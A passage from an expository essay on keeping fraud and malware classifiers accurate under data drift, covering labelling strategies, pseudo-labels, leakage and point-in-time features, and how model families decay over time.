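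A budget of 10% is also a lot of work. For an average Windows batch, analysts would have to label about 6,000 files a month, or 200 a day. A company that could review 80 out of 10,000 apps (0.8%) would be below the 1% row, and the bank, which checks 200 out of 100,000 payments (0.2%), is well below it. The study's analysts also returned labels immediately.

Over longer periods, careful selection can matter even more. In *CITADEL*, Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025) tested their detector on LAMDA, a dataset of about one million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with 2015 missing. LAMDA's standard split uses 2013 for training, the first half of 2014 for validation, and July 2014 to January 2025 for testing. With 400 new labels a month, random selection gave an average F1 of 36.1% and uncertainty sampling gave 75.7%. Their own rule, which adds up a case's uncertainty, its distance from labelled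 cases and the model's lack of confidence, reached 77.0%, so most of the benefit came from uncertainty sampling alone. Malware makes up half of LAMDA's apps in 2013 but only 23 of 44,663 in 2025, so random selection would find almost none at the end. That cannot explain the whole gap between random selection and uncertainty sampling, because malware was common in most of the earlier years.

The best rule for choosing which cases to check also depends on how the unchecked ones are labelled. Miller and colleagues automatically labelled a file malicious if the antivirus products agreed or if their detector gave it a high enough score, and they labelled the remaining unchecked files harmless. A review could therefore change the training data only by finding malware. Reviewing the highest-scoring files below the cut-off for automatic labelling caught 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty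 sampling. A bank that counts undisputed payments as genuine is in a similar position, so apart from its random checks, it might do best to review the payments that its filter only just let through.

### Letting the model label

Automatic labels of this kind are called pseudo-labels. In the simplest version, developers set a threshold such as 0.95. Payments that the filter scores at 0.95 or more enter the training data as fraudulent, and those it scores at 0.05 or less enter as genuine. The developers leave out the rest, retrain the filter, and repeat with the next batch.

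Retraining a model on its own predictions can work when the data change slowly. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) illustrates this with two groups of points that rotate around a centre. After a small turn, the old boundary still puts most points on the correct side, so retraining on the model's predictions turns the boundary with the points. A model that is never retrained eventually misclassifies most of them.

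Self-labelling fails when the model is confident and mistaken. If 100 payments a day from the new fraud scheme get a fraud score of 0.02, 3,000 of them enter a month's training data labelled as genuine, and the next filter will score such payments even lower. Researchers call this self-poisoning. An opponent could also cause it deliberately, because planted cases now have to fool only the current model. Alam et al. and Haque et al. acknowledge this risk and leave a full defence to future work.

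Minnei and colleagues found that retraining a detector with pseudo-labels alone gave a lower average F1 than never retraining it. This held for every combination they tried, with one threshold for both classes or a separate one for each, and with pseudo-labels for between 10% and 80% of each batch. On the Windows data, F1 was 66.3% without retraining and between 54.6% and 60.9% with pseudo-labels.

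Alam and colleagues report the opposite. On an Android dataset with the Drebin feature set, their method, ADAPT, raised F1 from 44.9% to 57.1% for XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. Retraining with true labels would have given 68.3%. On another Android dataset, APIGraph, ADAPT raised a neural network's F1 from 57.0% to 76.8%, while retraining with true labels would have given 89.0%.

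ADAPT chooses its pseudo-labels more carefully. It has a threshold for each class and moves it every month towards the model's average confidence in that class,

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the starting threshold, $\mu$ is the average confidence and $\lambda$ controls the size of the move. On APIGraph the starting thresholds were at least 0.96 for harmless apps but only 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. Alam and colleagues justify the gap by noting that malware often imitates harmless apps, while harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware. Minnei and colleagues instead set their thresholds to fill a quota, however unsure the detector was. That is only part of the explanation, since on the Windows data even a quota of 10%, which takes only the most confident predictions, lowered F1 by six points.

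ADAPT also used true labels from after the training period to find good thresholds. For the Android datasets, Alam and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings on six months of labelled apps, which came to more than 11,000 apps for Drebin. A bank short of recent labels could not do this, and a bank that had enough might get better results by training the model on them.

The two studies also measured success differently. Minnei and colleagues held the false positive rate at 1%, but Alam and colleagues let it vary. With XGBoost on APIGraph, ADAPT cut the share of malware missed from 42.7% to 22.2%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%. Lowering the original detector's threshold would have produced part of this change without retraining. This does not account for all of ADAPT's gains, because both rates fell for XGBoost on Drebin and for the neural network on APIGraph.

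Pseudo-labels may not account for all of those gains either. ADAPT also trains on altered copies of its examples and on blends of pairs of examples, a technique called mixup that makes models less overconfident. The detectors it was compared with did neither. Removing mixup lowered the neural network's F1 by 3.7 points in the first six months on APIGraph. On EMBER, XGBoost reached 93.5% with ADAPT and 93.1% when retrained on true labels without either technique, so better labels cannot explain the difference.

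EMBER also allows the closest comparison between the two studies, though Alam and colleagues used only the 2018 files. With a random forest, the model Minnei and colleagues used, ADAPT barely changed F1, which was 86.3% without it and 86.2% with it. An older self-training method in the same comparison flagged 91.8% of harmless files. Haque and colleagues had a similar failure when they applied FixMatch, a pseudo-labelling method for images, to four Android datasets without adapting it. The resulting detectors caught no malware.

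The two studies probably mean that simple pseudo-labelling is dangerous under drift, and that careful versions help some models when recent labels are available for tuning. Neither study shows that pseudo-labelling can replace those labels.

### Using both

Pseudo-labels are safer when the model has just learned from a few human labels. So Minnei and colleagues first had the analyst label the selected cases, then retrained the detector and let it label the cases it was most confident about. This improved on active learning alone when the budget for human labels was 1% on the Android data or 2% on the Windows data. Both results used BADGE, and the best share of pseudo-labels was only 20% of the batch for Android and 10% for Windows. The advantage faded as the budget grew.

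Minnei and colleagues show these gains only as curves over time, and they picked the pseudo-labelling settings that gave the best F1 in the test itself, which makes the combination look better than it is. They also say that combining the techniques can cut labelling costs by up to 90%, but the 10% rows of the table show that active learning alone achieves most of that saving.

Alam and colleagues report results for 50 human labels a month, about 4% of the new apps on Drebin and 2% on APIGraph. With XGBoost, uncertainty sampling alone reached an F1 of 81.3% on Drebin and 88.7% on APIGraph. Adding ADAPT raised these to 81.7% and 89.4%. ADAPT without the human labels reached only 57.1% and 73.2%, so a few well-chosen human labels helped far more than ADAPT's many automatic ones.

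Haque and colleagues' system, CITADEL, also uses both kinds of label. It makes two copies of each app's features, then randomly flips about 1% of the features in one copy and about 5% in the other. If the model is at least 95% confident in its answer for the lightly altered copy, it trains on the heavily altered copy with that answer as the label. The aim is to stop the model from depending on any single feature that attackers might abandon.

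CITADEL had an average F1 of 30.9% on LAMDA when it was trained once, on 2013 data. Adding 50 labels a month, less than 1% of a typical month's apps, raised this to 70.9%, and adding 400 raised it to 77.7%. These results are more hopeful for small labelling budgets than those of Minnei and colleagues. They are little help in judging the pseudo-labels, because the ablation study, which removes parts of the system in turn, has no run that keeps the selected human labels and drops the pseudo-labels. The comparison with other systems is also hard to interpret, because several of them flagged around 90% of LAMDA's harmless apps, which suggests that they had failed outright.

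### Measuring whether features still work

To explain why some updates worked better than others, Minnei and colleagues measured how many features kept their connection to malware. For each feature $j$, a statistical test compares its values in malicious and harmless cases. The indicator $a_j$ is $+1$ if higher values go with malware, $-1$ if they go with harmless software, and 0 if the test finds no significant link. They calculated it once on the training data and once on the next batch, and combined the results for all $d$ features into a stability score:

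$$\beta = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\Big(a_j^{\text{train}}\,a_j^{\text{next}} - \mathbb{1}\big[\,|a_j^{\text{train}}| + |a_j^{\text{next}}| = 1\,\big]\Big).$$

A feature adds one point if its link is the same in both datasets, and subtracts one if the link reverses or is present in only one of them. If six of ten features keep their link, one has its link reversed, one loses its link and two never had one, the score is $(6-1-1)/10 = 0.4$.

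Higher scores correlated with higher F1, at 0.58 on the Android data and 0.72 on the Windows data. Detectors that never retrained generally had the lowest stability, and those with full labelling had the highest. But the correlations pool several ways of retraining over the same periods, so a quarter that was hard for every detector counts several times. A feature can also lose its significance just because the new batch is smaller than the training set. Since the score needs true labels for the new batch, a bank that waits 60 days for disputes could use it to explain a fall in performance but not to detect one sooner.

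## Preparing data: features that change meaning and information from the future

Once the bank has labelled payments, it must turn them into a table that a training algorithm can use. Shuffling the rows, as Guo advises, does no harm in itself if each row keeps its date. Problems arise when the developer drops the dates or builds features from the shuffled rows.

A row of the bank's table holds an amount, a merchant and a card number. The bank needs earlier rows to tell whether a payment is the card's fifth in ten minutes, or whether the customer has bought from the merchant before. It can calculate these features only if it knows when each payment was made.

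Lost dates are hard to recover. DREBIN, a widely used collection of Android apps, came without the dates on which its malicious apps appeared. In *Machine Learning (In) Security*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2023) warn that this exposes every study that uses DREBIN to leakage, the use of information in training that would not be available at prediction time. Researchers usually fall back on the date when somebody first submitted each app to VirusTotal, but that date can be late. The collection was complete by October 2012, yet 37 of its apps did not reach VirusTotal until 2013 or 2014.

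### Steps that store a period

Most preparation steps calculate something from the training data and apply it unchanged to every later case. Scaling stores a mean and a standard deviation. Encoding a category stores the list of values in the training data, so a type of merchant that appears later is grouped with all other new types under "other", however risky it is.

The preparation step fills in missing values with a stored typical value, such as a median merchant age of six years. This does little harm while only 2% of payments lack the merchant's age. But if a new payment app never sends that field, all its merchants will appear to be six years old, including those that opened yesterday. Adding a second feature that records whether the age was missing lets the model treat these cases differently after retraining.

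Feature selection keeps only the columns judged useful at the time. If a bank dropped the "paid by phone" column when hardly anyone paid by phone, it cannot learn from that column later unless it kept the raw data. The stability score described earlier would not reveal the loss if the bank calculated the score only on the columns it kept.

Text features need a vocabulary, a stored list of words that the model counts. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2022), in *Fast & Furious*, tested what happens when this list goes out of date. They described each Android app by eight kinds of text, such as the names of its permissions and its source-code classes, and kept the 100 most frequent words of each kind. Then they ran about 285,000 apps from AndroZoo through a classifier in date order. When a drift detector signalled a change, one version updated the classifier but kept the old vocabulary, and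 the other rebuilt both from recent apps. The table gives F1 in per cent for four drift detectors and two classifiers.

| Drift detector | Random forest: vocabulary kept / rebuilt | Linear classifier: vocabulary kept / rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| DDM | 70.8 / 69.9 | 71.2 / 73.8 |
| EDDM | 39.5 / 39.3 | 42.5 / 41.8 |
| ADWIN | 65.9 / 75.1 | 74.0 / 74.3 |
| KSWIN | 71.8 / 73.2 | 72.4 / 67.1 |

*Machine Learning (In) Security* later cites the nine-point gain with ADWIN and the random forest as evidence for updating the vocabulary. That gain is the largest of eight comparisons, and rebuilding lowered F1 in four of them. On DREBIN, rebuilding helped in six of eight comparisons, by at most 2.2 points. Rebuilding also discarded the old classifier and what it had learned from older apps, so even the large gain may not come from the new words. A stale vocabulary is a weakness, but these results don't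 show that replacing it at every alarm reliably fixes the problem.

### Rescaling by period

Numbers can go out of date even when the list of features stays the same. Suppose a bank's payment amounts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the bank raises an alert for any payment above 130. That is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so 6.7% of payments trigger an alert. After three years of 8% annual inflation, the mean is 126 and the standard deviation is 25.2. A payment of 130 is now only 0.16 standard deviations above the mean, so about 44% of payments trigger an alert, although customers are buying the same things.

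The bank can repair this by scaling each payment with the mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ of its own period,

$$z = \frac{x - \mu_t}{\sigma_t},$$

and raising an alert when $z$ is above 1.5. The alert level rises with prices, from 130 to about 164, and the alert again fires on 6.7% of payments. The bank needs no labels for this, so it doesn't have to wait 60 days for disputes.

Now suppose that prices stay flat but customers start using their cards for larger purchases, which raises the mean and standard deviation by the same 26%, and that a payment above 130 is as risky as before. The share of payments in the risky range rises from 6.7% to 44%. The rescaled alert still fires on only 6.7%, so 37 of every 100 payments are in the risky range but raise no alert.

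The amounts are identical in the two cases, so the bank cannot tell from them alone which rule to use. If the bank divides every amount by a consumer price index, the alert level rises to 164 in the first case and stays at 130 in the second.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, describe the same problem as a difference between two meanings of a feature. A salary has an "objective" meaning as a sum of money and a "subjective" meaning relative to other salaries, as in "high income". Their method learns an adjustment for each feature $x_i$ that depends on the date $t$:

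$$\tilde{x}_i = \gamma_i(t)\,\mathrm{YJ}\big(x_i;\lambda_i(t)\big) + \beta_i(t).$$

Here $\gamma_i$ stretches the feature, $\beta_i$ shifts it, and the Yeo–Johnson transformation YJ changes its skewness. For $x \ge 0$ it equals $((x+1)^{\lambda}-1)/\lambda$, which leaves $x$ unchanged when $\lambda = 1$ and compresses large values when $\lambda$ is smaller. The bank's rescaling is the special case $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 1/\sigma_t$ and $\beta = -\mu_t/\sigma_t$. A small neural network computes the three parameters from the date. Because training adjusts this network to reduce prediction errors, the method can preserve a real rise in risk if the labelled data contain one, but it has to extrapolate for future dates.

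Cai and Ye tested the method on TabReD, a benchmark of eight datasets with dates. Applying it to the inputs, the inner layers and the output improved a standard neural network by 2.09% on average. Adjusting only the inputs, the step closest to data preparation, gave 1.83%, which is most of the benefit. These gains are modest. On one dataset, the network's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.551 without the adjustment and 0.553 with it, while a plain linear model reached 0.823.

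A simpler way to keep a feature useful for longer is to make it coarser. In her notes for a Stanford course on machine-learning systems, Huyen (2022) gives the example of predicting whether a user will download an app. The app's exact rank in the store is informative but changes quickly. Its band, such as "top 10" or "11 to 100", changes much less often, though it carries less information.

### Information from the future

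Rescaling by period can cause leakage. If the bank scales a payment made on 3 March by the average for the whole of March, it uses four weeks of payments that had not happened yet. Using the average of the previous 30 days avoids this, and at 8% annual inflation that average lags current prices by only about 0.3%.

Leakage from an average is usually small, but leakage from feature selection can be large. Suppose a developer has 100 payments, half of them fraudulent, and 1,000 features that are random coin flips. The feature that best matches the labels will match about 66 of them by luck. If the developer chooses it using all 100 payments and then sets 20 aside for testing, it will match about 66% of those too, because the developer used their labels to choose it. On new payments it will be right half the time. The developer should set the test cases aside first and use only the rest to calculate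 averages, build vocabularies and select features.

Balancing the classes can also leak information from the future. SMOTE, a common balancing method, creates artificial examples of the rarer class by placing them between pairs of similar real ones. Ceschin and colleagues point out that if SMOTE ignores dates, artificial examples that resemble later attacks can end up among the earliest training data.

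A less obvious leak comes from tables that the bank overwrites. Suppose each customer's record holds the number of frauds she has ever reported. A thief uses her card on 3 March, she reports it on 20 April, and in June the bank joins its old payments to the customer table to make training data. The 3 March payment now has a count of one, as does almost every other reported fraud, while most genuine payments have a count of zero. The filter learns to rely on the count and does very well on held-out payments, which contain the same error. In use, the filter gets the count at the moment of payment, which is usually zero because the victim has not yet reported the fraud.

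Later corrections to records have the same effect. A merchant's risk rating may go up only after disputes arrive, but a table downloaded today attaches the new rating to old payments. Ceschin and colleagues report that antivirus verdicts may take 20 or 30 days to settle after a new threat appears. A malware detector whose features include today's verdicts on old files would learn from information that did not exist when those files arrived.

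The remedy is to rebuild every feature as it stood at the time of the prediction, which practitioners call a point-in-time feature. For a payment at time $t$,

$$x(t) = g\big(\{\,r : a_r \le t\,\}\big),$$

where $a_r$ is the time when record $r$ became available to the filter and $g$ is the calculation, such as a count. Using the time of the event instead of $a_r$ is a common mistake. For another payment by the same customer on 10 April, the fraud of 3 March was already in the past, but the bank didn't hear of it until ten days later, so the count should still be zero. If a nightly job updates the counts, a report filed in the morning becomes available only after midnight, and the training data should reproduce that delay too.

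This requires the bank to save each correction as a new record with its own date. If it has been overwriting its tables, it cannot recover the old values and has to start keeping a history now. The bank could also save the exact features that the filter receives with each payment, but a feature invented next year would have no saved history.

### How common leakage is

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 published papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, their running list at Princeton University, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews covering 648 affected papers across 30 fields.

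Nineteen of the 41 reviews found faults of the kinds described above: preparation or feature selection that included the test data, or features the model should not have had. Only four mention leakage across time. Many of the others found a more basic fault, such as having no separate test data.

The total is a poor guide to how common leakage is across science, because reviewers choose which fields and papers to examine. One review of legal research examined 171 papers and contributed 156 of the 648, while one neuroimaging review found leakage in 18 of 122. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that the total is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. That seems likely for the absolute number, because most papers have never been checked for leakage.

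Kapoor and Narayanan's own study of civil-war prediction shows how much leakage can change a conclusion. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older method. One had filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two had incorrectly reused a dataset filled in this way, and one had used features that stood in for the outcome. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better in any of the four cases. The errors were in the code and data, so no reader could have found them in the papers' text. The researchers propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" arguing that their model has no leakage, though checking it still requires the code.

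### Features that are cheap to fake

Point-in-time features record the past accurately, but an opponent can still make them useless. Suppose a successful fraud is worth 200 to a thief, and the filter catches half of all frauds. Adding the phone's language setting as a feature raises the share caught to 80%, while adding the account's age instead raises it to 65%, so the language setting looks like the better choice.

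A thief who fakes the language setting gets through 30 percentage points more often, which is worth 60 per attempt, and changing the setting costs almost nothing. Thieves will do it, and detection will fall back to 50% or lower, since the filter now treats the faked setting as a sign of a genuine payment. Faking the account's age is worth only 30 per attempt. If an old account costs 50 to buy, thieves won't bother, and detection stays at 65%. In general, a feature that raises detection by $\Delta$ keeps its value while

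$$c > \Delta v,$$

where $c$ is the cost of faking it for one attempt and $v$ is what a successful attempt is worth. A more powerful feature therefore has to be more expensive to fake. If account age had raised detection by 30 points, buying old accounts would have been worthwhile.

Once an opponent has automated a trick, each further attempt takes little effort. Ceschin and colleagues describe two ways to disguise malware without changing what it does. Attackers can target detectors that read a file's raw bytes by appending text from harmless programs, which never runs. They can target detectors that use characteristics such as a file's size and imported libraries by hiding the malware inside a harmless-looking program that unpacks it later. In one example that combined the two methods, detectors went from classifying a file as malware with 91.7% average confidence to classifying it as harmless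 with 93.3%.

Features based on a program's internal structure or its behaviour are harder to fake, because the malware still has to do its work, but attackers can also rearrange a program's structure to resemble legitimate software. These features can also take much more computing time. In a comparison that Ceschin and colleagues cite, classifying a file took 0.002 seconds from its raw bytes and 526 seconds from watching it run. For 10,000 files a day, the first method would need 20 seconds of computing and the second would need about 61 machines running around the clock. The slower method was also less accurate, at about 85% against 90%, so it would have an advantage only once attackers had adapted to the faster one.

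### Changes in upstream software

A feature can also change because somebody edits the software that produces it. Huyen writes that a large percentage of apparent data shifts on monitoring dashboards come from internal errors. Her examples include an age that switches from years to months, features scaled with statistics from the wrong data, and a bug that turned one of her own team's features into missing values. She does not measure that percentage, but she cites a review by two Google engineers of 96 failures in a large machine-learning system over 15 years. Sixty of those failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, often faulty data joins or scheduling errors.

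Cloudflare (2025) described one such failure. The company handles traffic for many websites and uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file listing its features, about 60 in all, and Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes to keep up with new kinds of bots. After engineers changed the permissions on a database on 18 November 2025, the query that built the file returned duplicate rows, which pushed the number of features past the software's limit of 200.

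Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time. The new version crashed, and visitors to many sites got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots also blocked many human visitors. Cloudflare's staff first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic in about three hours by stopping the release of new files and putting back an old one.

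Automatic checks on each feature's range and permitted values would catch many of these errors, such as an age of 480, which is clearly in months. Smaller changes are harder to catch. If an update to the bank's software adds sales tax to the payment amount and raises every figure by 20%, no single amount looks wrong, but the share of payments that trigger the alert at 130 rises from 6.7% to about 34%. Inflation of 8% a year would take more than two years to raise amounts that much, so the speed of the change suggests a software fault. Rescaling by period would bring the alert rate back to normal within weeks and hide the fault, so the bank should also monitor the amounts before it rescales them.

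## Choosing a model: accuracy now and accuracy later

For the third step, Guo's tutorial uses a straight line to separate wine from beer. Countless other curves would separate the same drinks, and the data alone don't determine which one to use. The developer narrows the options by choosing a family of models, because each family represents some patterns easily and others badly or not at all. Researchers call these built-in assumptions the family's inductive bias.

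In the fraud example, a linear model adds up a separate contribution from each feature. It can treat both small charges and unfamiliar merchants as risky, but it cannot treat the combination as riskier than the sum of the two. A decision tree can, because it splits the payments by one feature and then by another. A convolutional network, long a standard choice for images, applies the same small filters all over a picture, so it can learn what a collar looks like once and recognise it anywhere. A plain network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), does not reuse filters this way, so it must learn the collar separately for each position.

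Training favours whatever works on the training cases, even if it will soon stop working. Suppose one cue gives the right answer 95% of the time today but loses 10 percentage points a year, while another stays right 75% of the time. A model that can use both will follow the first cue. A model that can use only the second starts 20 points less accurate, matches the other model after two years and is more accurate after that.

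This example doesn't explain why the stronger cue should be the one that fades. In fraud detection, the stronger cue should fade first because fraudsters gain most by faking the features that catch them most often. Where there is no opponent, the only way to know whether the most useful cues also fade soonest is to measure.

### A century of school portraits

Holzinger and Colletti looked for such a pattern in three collections of dated material. Yearbook, which covers the longest period, contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. The model has to classify each student as male or female. Hairstyles, clothes and image quality changed over the century, while the numbers of male and female students stayed roughly equal.

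The researchers trained four families of network, each in three sizes: MLPs, convolutional networks, residual networks (convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and vision transformers, which compare patches of a picture and have few built-in assumptions about how the patches are arranged. They also tested nine networks, called encoders, that other developers had already trained on large image collections. They froze the encoders and trained only a linear classifier on top of each.

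For each year $i$, they trained every model on 70% of the portraits up to and including that year and tested it on every year $j$. The results form a matrix with entries $M_{ij}$, which they summarise in three numbers:

$$\text{same-period} = \operatorname{mean}_i M_{ii}, \qquad \text{future} = \operatorname{mean}_{j>i} M_{ij}, \qquad \text{decay} = \text{same-period} - \text{future}.$$

The table averages their scores within each family and adds the largest convolutional network and the smallest MLP. Guessing would get 50% right, so the last column gives decay as a share of each model's lead over guessing.

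| Yearbook | Same-period accuracy | Future accuracy | Decay in points | Share of lead lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 90.7% | 77.4% | 13.3 | 33% |
| Residual | 88.7% | 75.6% | 13.1 | 34% |
| MLP | 80.0% | 69.3% | 10.7 | 36% |
| Vision transformer | 72.9% | 63.7% | 9.2 | 40% |
| Frozen encoders | 71.8% | 62.6% | 9.1 | 42% |
| Largest convolutional | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Smallest MLP | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |

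Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that fit a period most closely degrade fastest, because they learn details specific to that period. They add that accuracy on data from the same period does not predict robustness over time.

That claim is about decay, and low decay is a poor reason to choose a model, because random guessing doesn't decay at all. The smallest MLP lost about half as many accuracy points as the largest convolutional network, but it was still almost 17 points less accurate on future years. It also lost a larger share of its lead over guessing. Across all 21 models, the correlation between same-period and future accuracy works out to 0.996, and each extra point of accuracy in the training period goes with about 0.77 of a point later. The model with the best same-period accuracy was also the most accurate on future years.

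Even as an account of decay, the explanation depends heavily on the results for the smallest MLP. The medium-sized MLP lost 12.7 points, slightly more than the smallest convolutional network (12.3), and was less accurate on future years. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the families for capacity, so size and inductive bias are partly confounded. Their maps of which pixels influenced each answer show that the convolutional network relied on a tighter area around the eyes when its training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, but the maps cannot establish that cues around the eyes go out of date sooner than others.

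### Harder years and stale models

Decay also mixes two different things. For a model trained up to year $i$ and tested on year $j$,

$$M_{ii} - M_{ij} = (M_{ii} - M_{jj}) + (M_{jj} - M_{ij}).$$

The first bracket is positive if year $j$ is harder than year $i$ even for a model with up-to-date training. The second is the accuracy that retraining would have recovered, so only the second is a loss in accuracy from keeping an old model.

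Both matter for the portraits. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) plotted numerical representations of the portraits decade by decade and found that the male and female clusters, well separated at first, overlapped more and more. This overlap would lower scores on later portraits even for a newly trained model. However, difficulty did not rise steadily. Convolutional networks trained up to 1944 did 16.7 points worse on later years than on 1944, but those trained up to 1978 did 5.3 points better on later years than on 1978, because the later years were easier.

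Holzinger and Colletti also plot accuracy against the gap between training and testing. The curves converge and then cross at the longest gaps, where every model is close to guessing. They don't say how many years pass before the crossing, but for a reasonably trained model it must be decades. Convolutional networks trained up to 1944 averaged 80.3% over all the years to 2013, against 70.0% for the MLPs. The longest gaps include only models with very early cutoffs (1933 or earlier for a gap of 80 years), which had few portraits to learn from. With training data from 1905 alone, no model reached 51% on later years. The crossing therefore gives little support for choosing a weaker model today.

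### Reviews and abstracts

The two text collections cover shorter periods. One is a sample of 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023. The model predicts the star rating and is scored by squared error, averaged so that each rating counts equally, and lower is better. The other contains abstracts posted from 2000 to 2025 on arXiv, a site for research papers. The model assigns them to seven subjects and is scored by the AUC averaged over subjects.

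A frozen language encoder called RoBERTa gives all four trained families the same numerical representation of the words. The feed-forward networks average the words and ignore their order. Convolutional networks pick up short phrases, recurrent networks process the words in sequence, and transformers relate every word to every other.

| Family | Reviews: same-period / future error | Increase | Abstracts: same-period / future AUC | Decrease in points |
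|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.761 / 0.841 | 0.080 | 97.5% / 94.5% | 3.0 |
| Convolutional | 0.777 / 0.872 | 0.095 | 97.9% / 94.8% | 3.1 |
| Recurrent | 0.697 / 0.813 | 0.117 | 98.0% / 95.0% | 3.0 |
| Transformer | 0.710 / 0.802 | 0.092 | 97.9% / 95.0% | 2.9 |
| Frozen encoders | 0.921 / 0.996 | 0.075 | 95.5% / 91.4% | 4.1 |

On the reviews, the recurrent networks got worse fastest but still had a lower future error than the feed-forward networks. Holzinger and Colletti write that the ranking reverses far enough into the future. In their table, the recurrent networks had a lower future error than the feed-forward ones for the training cutoffs in 2017, 2020 and 2023, and a higher one only when the training data stopped in the first half of 2014 (1.101 against 0.993). For that cutoff too, the transformers had the lowest future error, although they fitted the training period more closely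 than the feed-forward networks did.

On the abstracts, the four trained families hardly differ in accuracy or decay. Holzinger and Colletti think this is because RoBERTa's representation already captures a paper's topic, so no family gains an advantage that it could later lose. RoBERTa was also trained on text from well after the earliest cutoffs. The authors note that the shared encoder limits what these two tests can reveal about inductive bias, because the families differ only in the small networks on top of it.

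The encoder DeBERTa-v3 had the smallest increase in error of any model on the reviews but the second-largest loss on the abstracts. A model that is steady on one task may not be steady on another, so a bank would have to measure decay on its own payments.

### Tables from industry

A bank's payments are closer to the data in *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark on which Cai and Ye tested their date-dependent features. Its eight datasets come from real applications such as loans, insurance and deliveries. The main comparison tests every model on cases later than its training data.

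The table gives results for seven models, with XGBoost representing the tree ensembles. MLP-PLR is a plain network that first expands each number into a richer learned representation, and its ensemble averages the predictions of several such networks. TabR and ModernNCA are retrieval-based models, which find similar cases in the training data and use those cases' answers. The average rank covers all eight datasets.

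| Model | Average rank | Loan default (AUC) | Offer redeemed (AUC) | Delivery time (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-PLR ensemble | 2.4 | 0.859 | 0.598 | 0.552 |
| XGBoost | 2.9 | 0.867 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| MLP-PLR | 3.8 | 0.857 | 0.596 | 0.553 |
| MLP | 5.0 | 0.855 | 0.602 | 0.550 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 0.853 | 0.577 | 0.550 |
| TabR | 6.0 | 0.850 | 0.594 | 0.551 |
| Linear | 8.8 | 0.817 | 0.567 | 0.558 |

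Retrieval models had beaten tree ensembles by a sizeable margin on older benchmarks, which mostly used random test sets. To find out how much the test set mattered, Rubachev and colleagues made three date-based splits and three random splits of the same sizes, and compared XGBoost, MLP, MLP-PLR and a version of the retrieval model TabR on both. XGBoost's lead over the networks was smaller on the date-based test sets for six of the eight tables. On random splits, TabR beat the plain MLP on two tables and XGBoost on another. In the main comparison, which split by date, TabR did worse than the MLP on those two tables.

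They suggest two reasons why retrieval does worse on these tables. Old cases may be misleading neighbours for new ones, and the many noisy or overlapping features may make it hard to find the right neighbours. The features were the same in both kinds of split, so their experiment favours the first reason as the explanation for the change in ranking.

The differences between models are often small. On delivery times, the first six models in the table differ by only about 1%, and the order also depends on which period the developers use for tuning. A bank choosing between XGBoost and an ensemble of networks could reasonably try both. Developers have a stronger reason not to rely on retrieval without a date-based test, at least where old cases go out of date.

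Rubachev and colleagues tested two methods designed to resist distribution shift, and neither improved on an ordinary MLP overall. One method retrained the MLP's last layer on the newest 20% of the training data, and the other trained an MLP to represent different periods in similar ways.

### When better now means better later

The close link between present and future accuracy on the portraits fits an older finding. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained or collected more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large networks. They tested each one on data like its training data and on data from a different source, place or period. For many of these shifts the results lay close to a straight line,

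$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy after the shift}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy before it}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. One test used satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and later test images from 2016 to 2018. The line explained 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Larger training sets, longer training and different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

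This is consistent with the decay that Holzinger and Colletti measured. Models on such a line can keep the same ranking even if they all lose accuracy and the best one loses the most points. A developer who has to pick one model cares mainly about the ranking.

The line has exceptions, though. Miller, Taori and colleagues found a much weaker relation for slides of breast tissue from different hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy on slides from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the relation can even reverse when the training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. A flexible model can fit a wrong label by giving weight to irrelevant features. This may barely reduce accuracy while those features keep their usual values, but it causes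 errors once they change.

The bank's data could meet both conditions. Some frauds are labelled "genuine" because nobody disputed them, and a table with hundreds of columns will include some that have nothing to do with fraud. Same-period accuracy is therefore a good way to shortlist models, but the bank should test the shortlisted models on later payments before choosing one.

### Models trained on other data first

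The results for frozen encoders give little support to the idea that pretraining on broad data helps by making a model less dependent on patterns specific to one period. On the portraits, these encoders had the smallest average decay but also the lowest future accuracy, and with training data up to 1944, they lost 21.4 points, more than any other family. The test was hard for them because the portraits were tiny and only the final linear classifier could adapt. Miller, Taori and colleagues found that pretrained models sometimes followed the same line as other models, as on the satellite images, but followed a different one on wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

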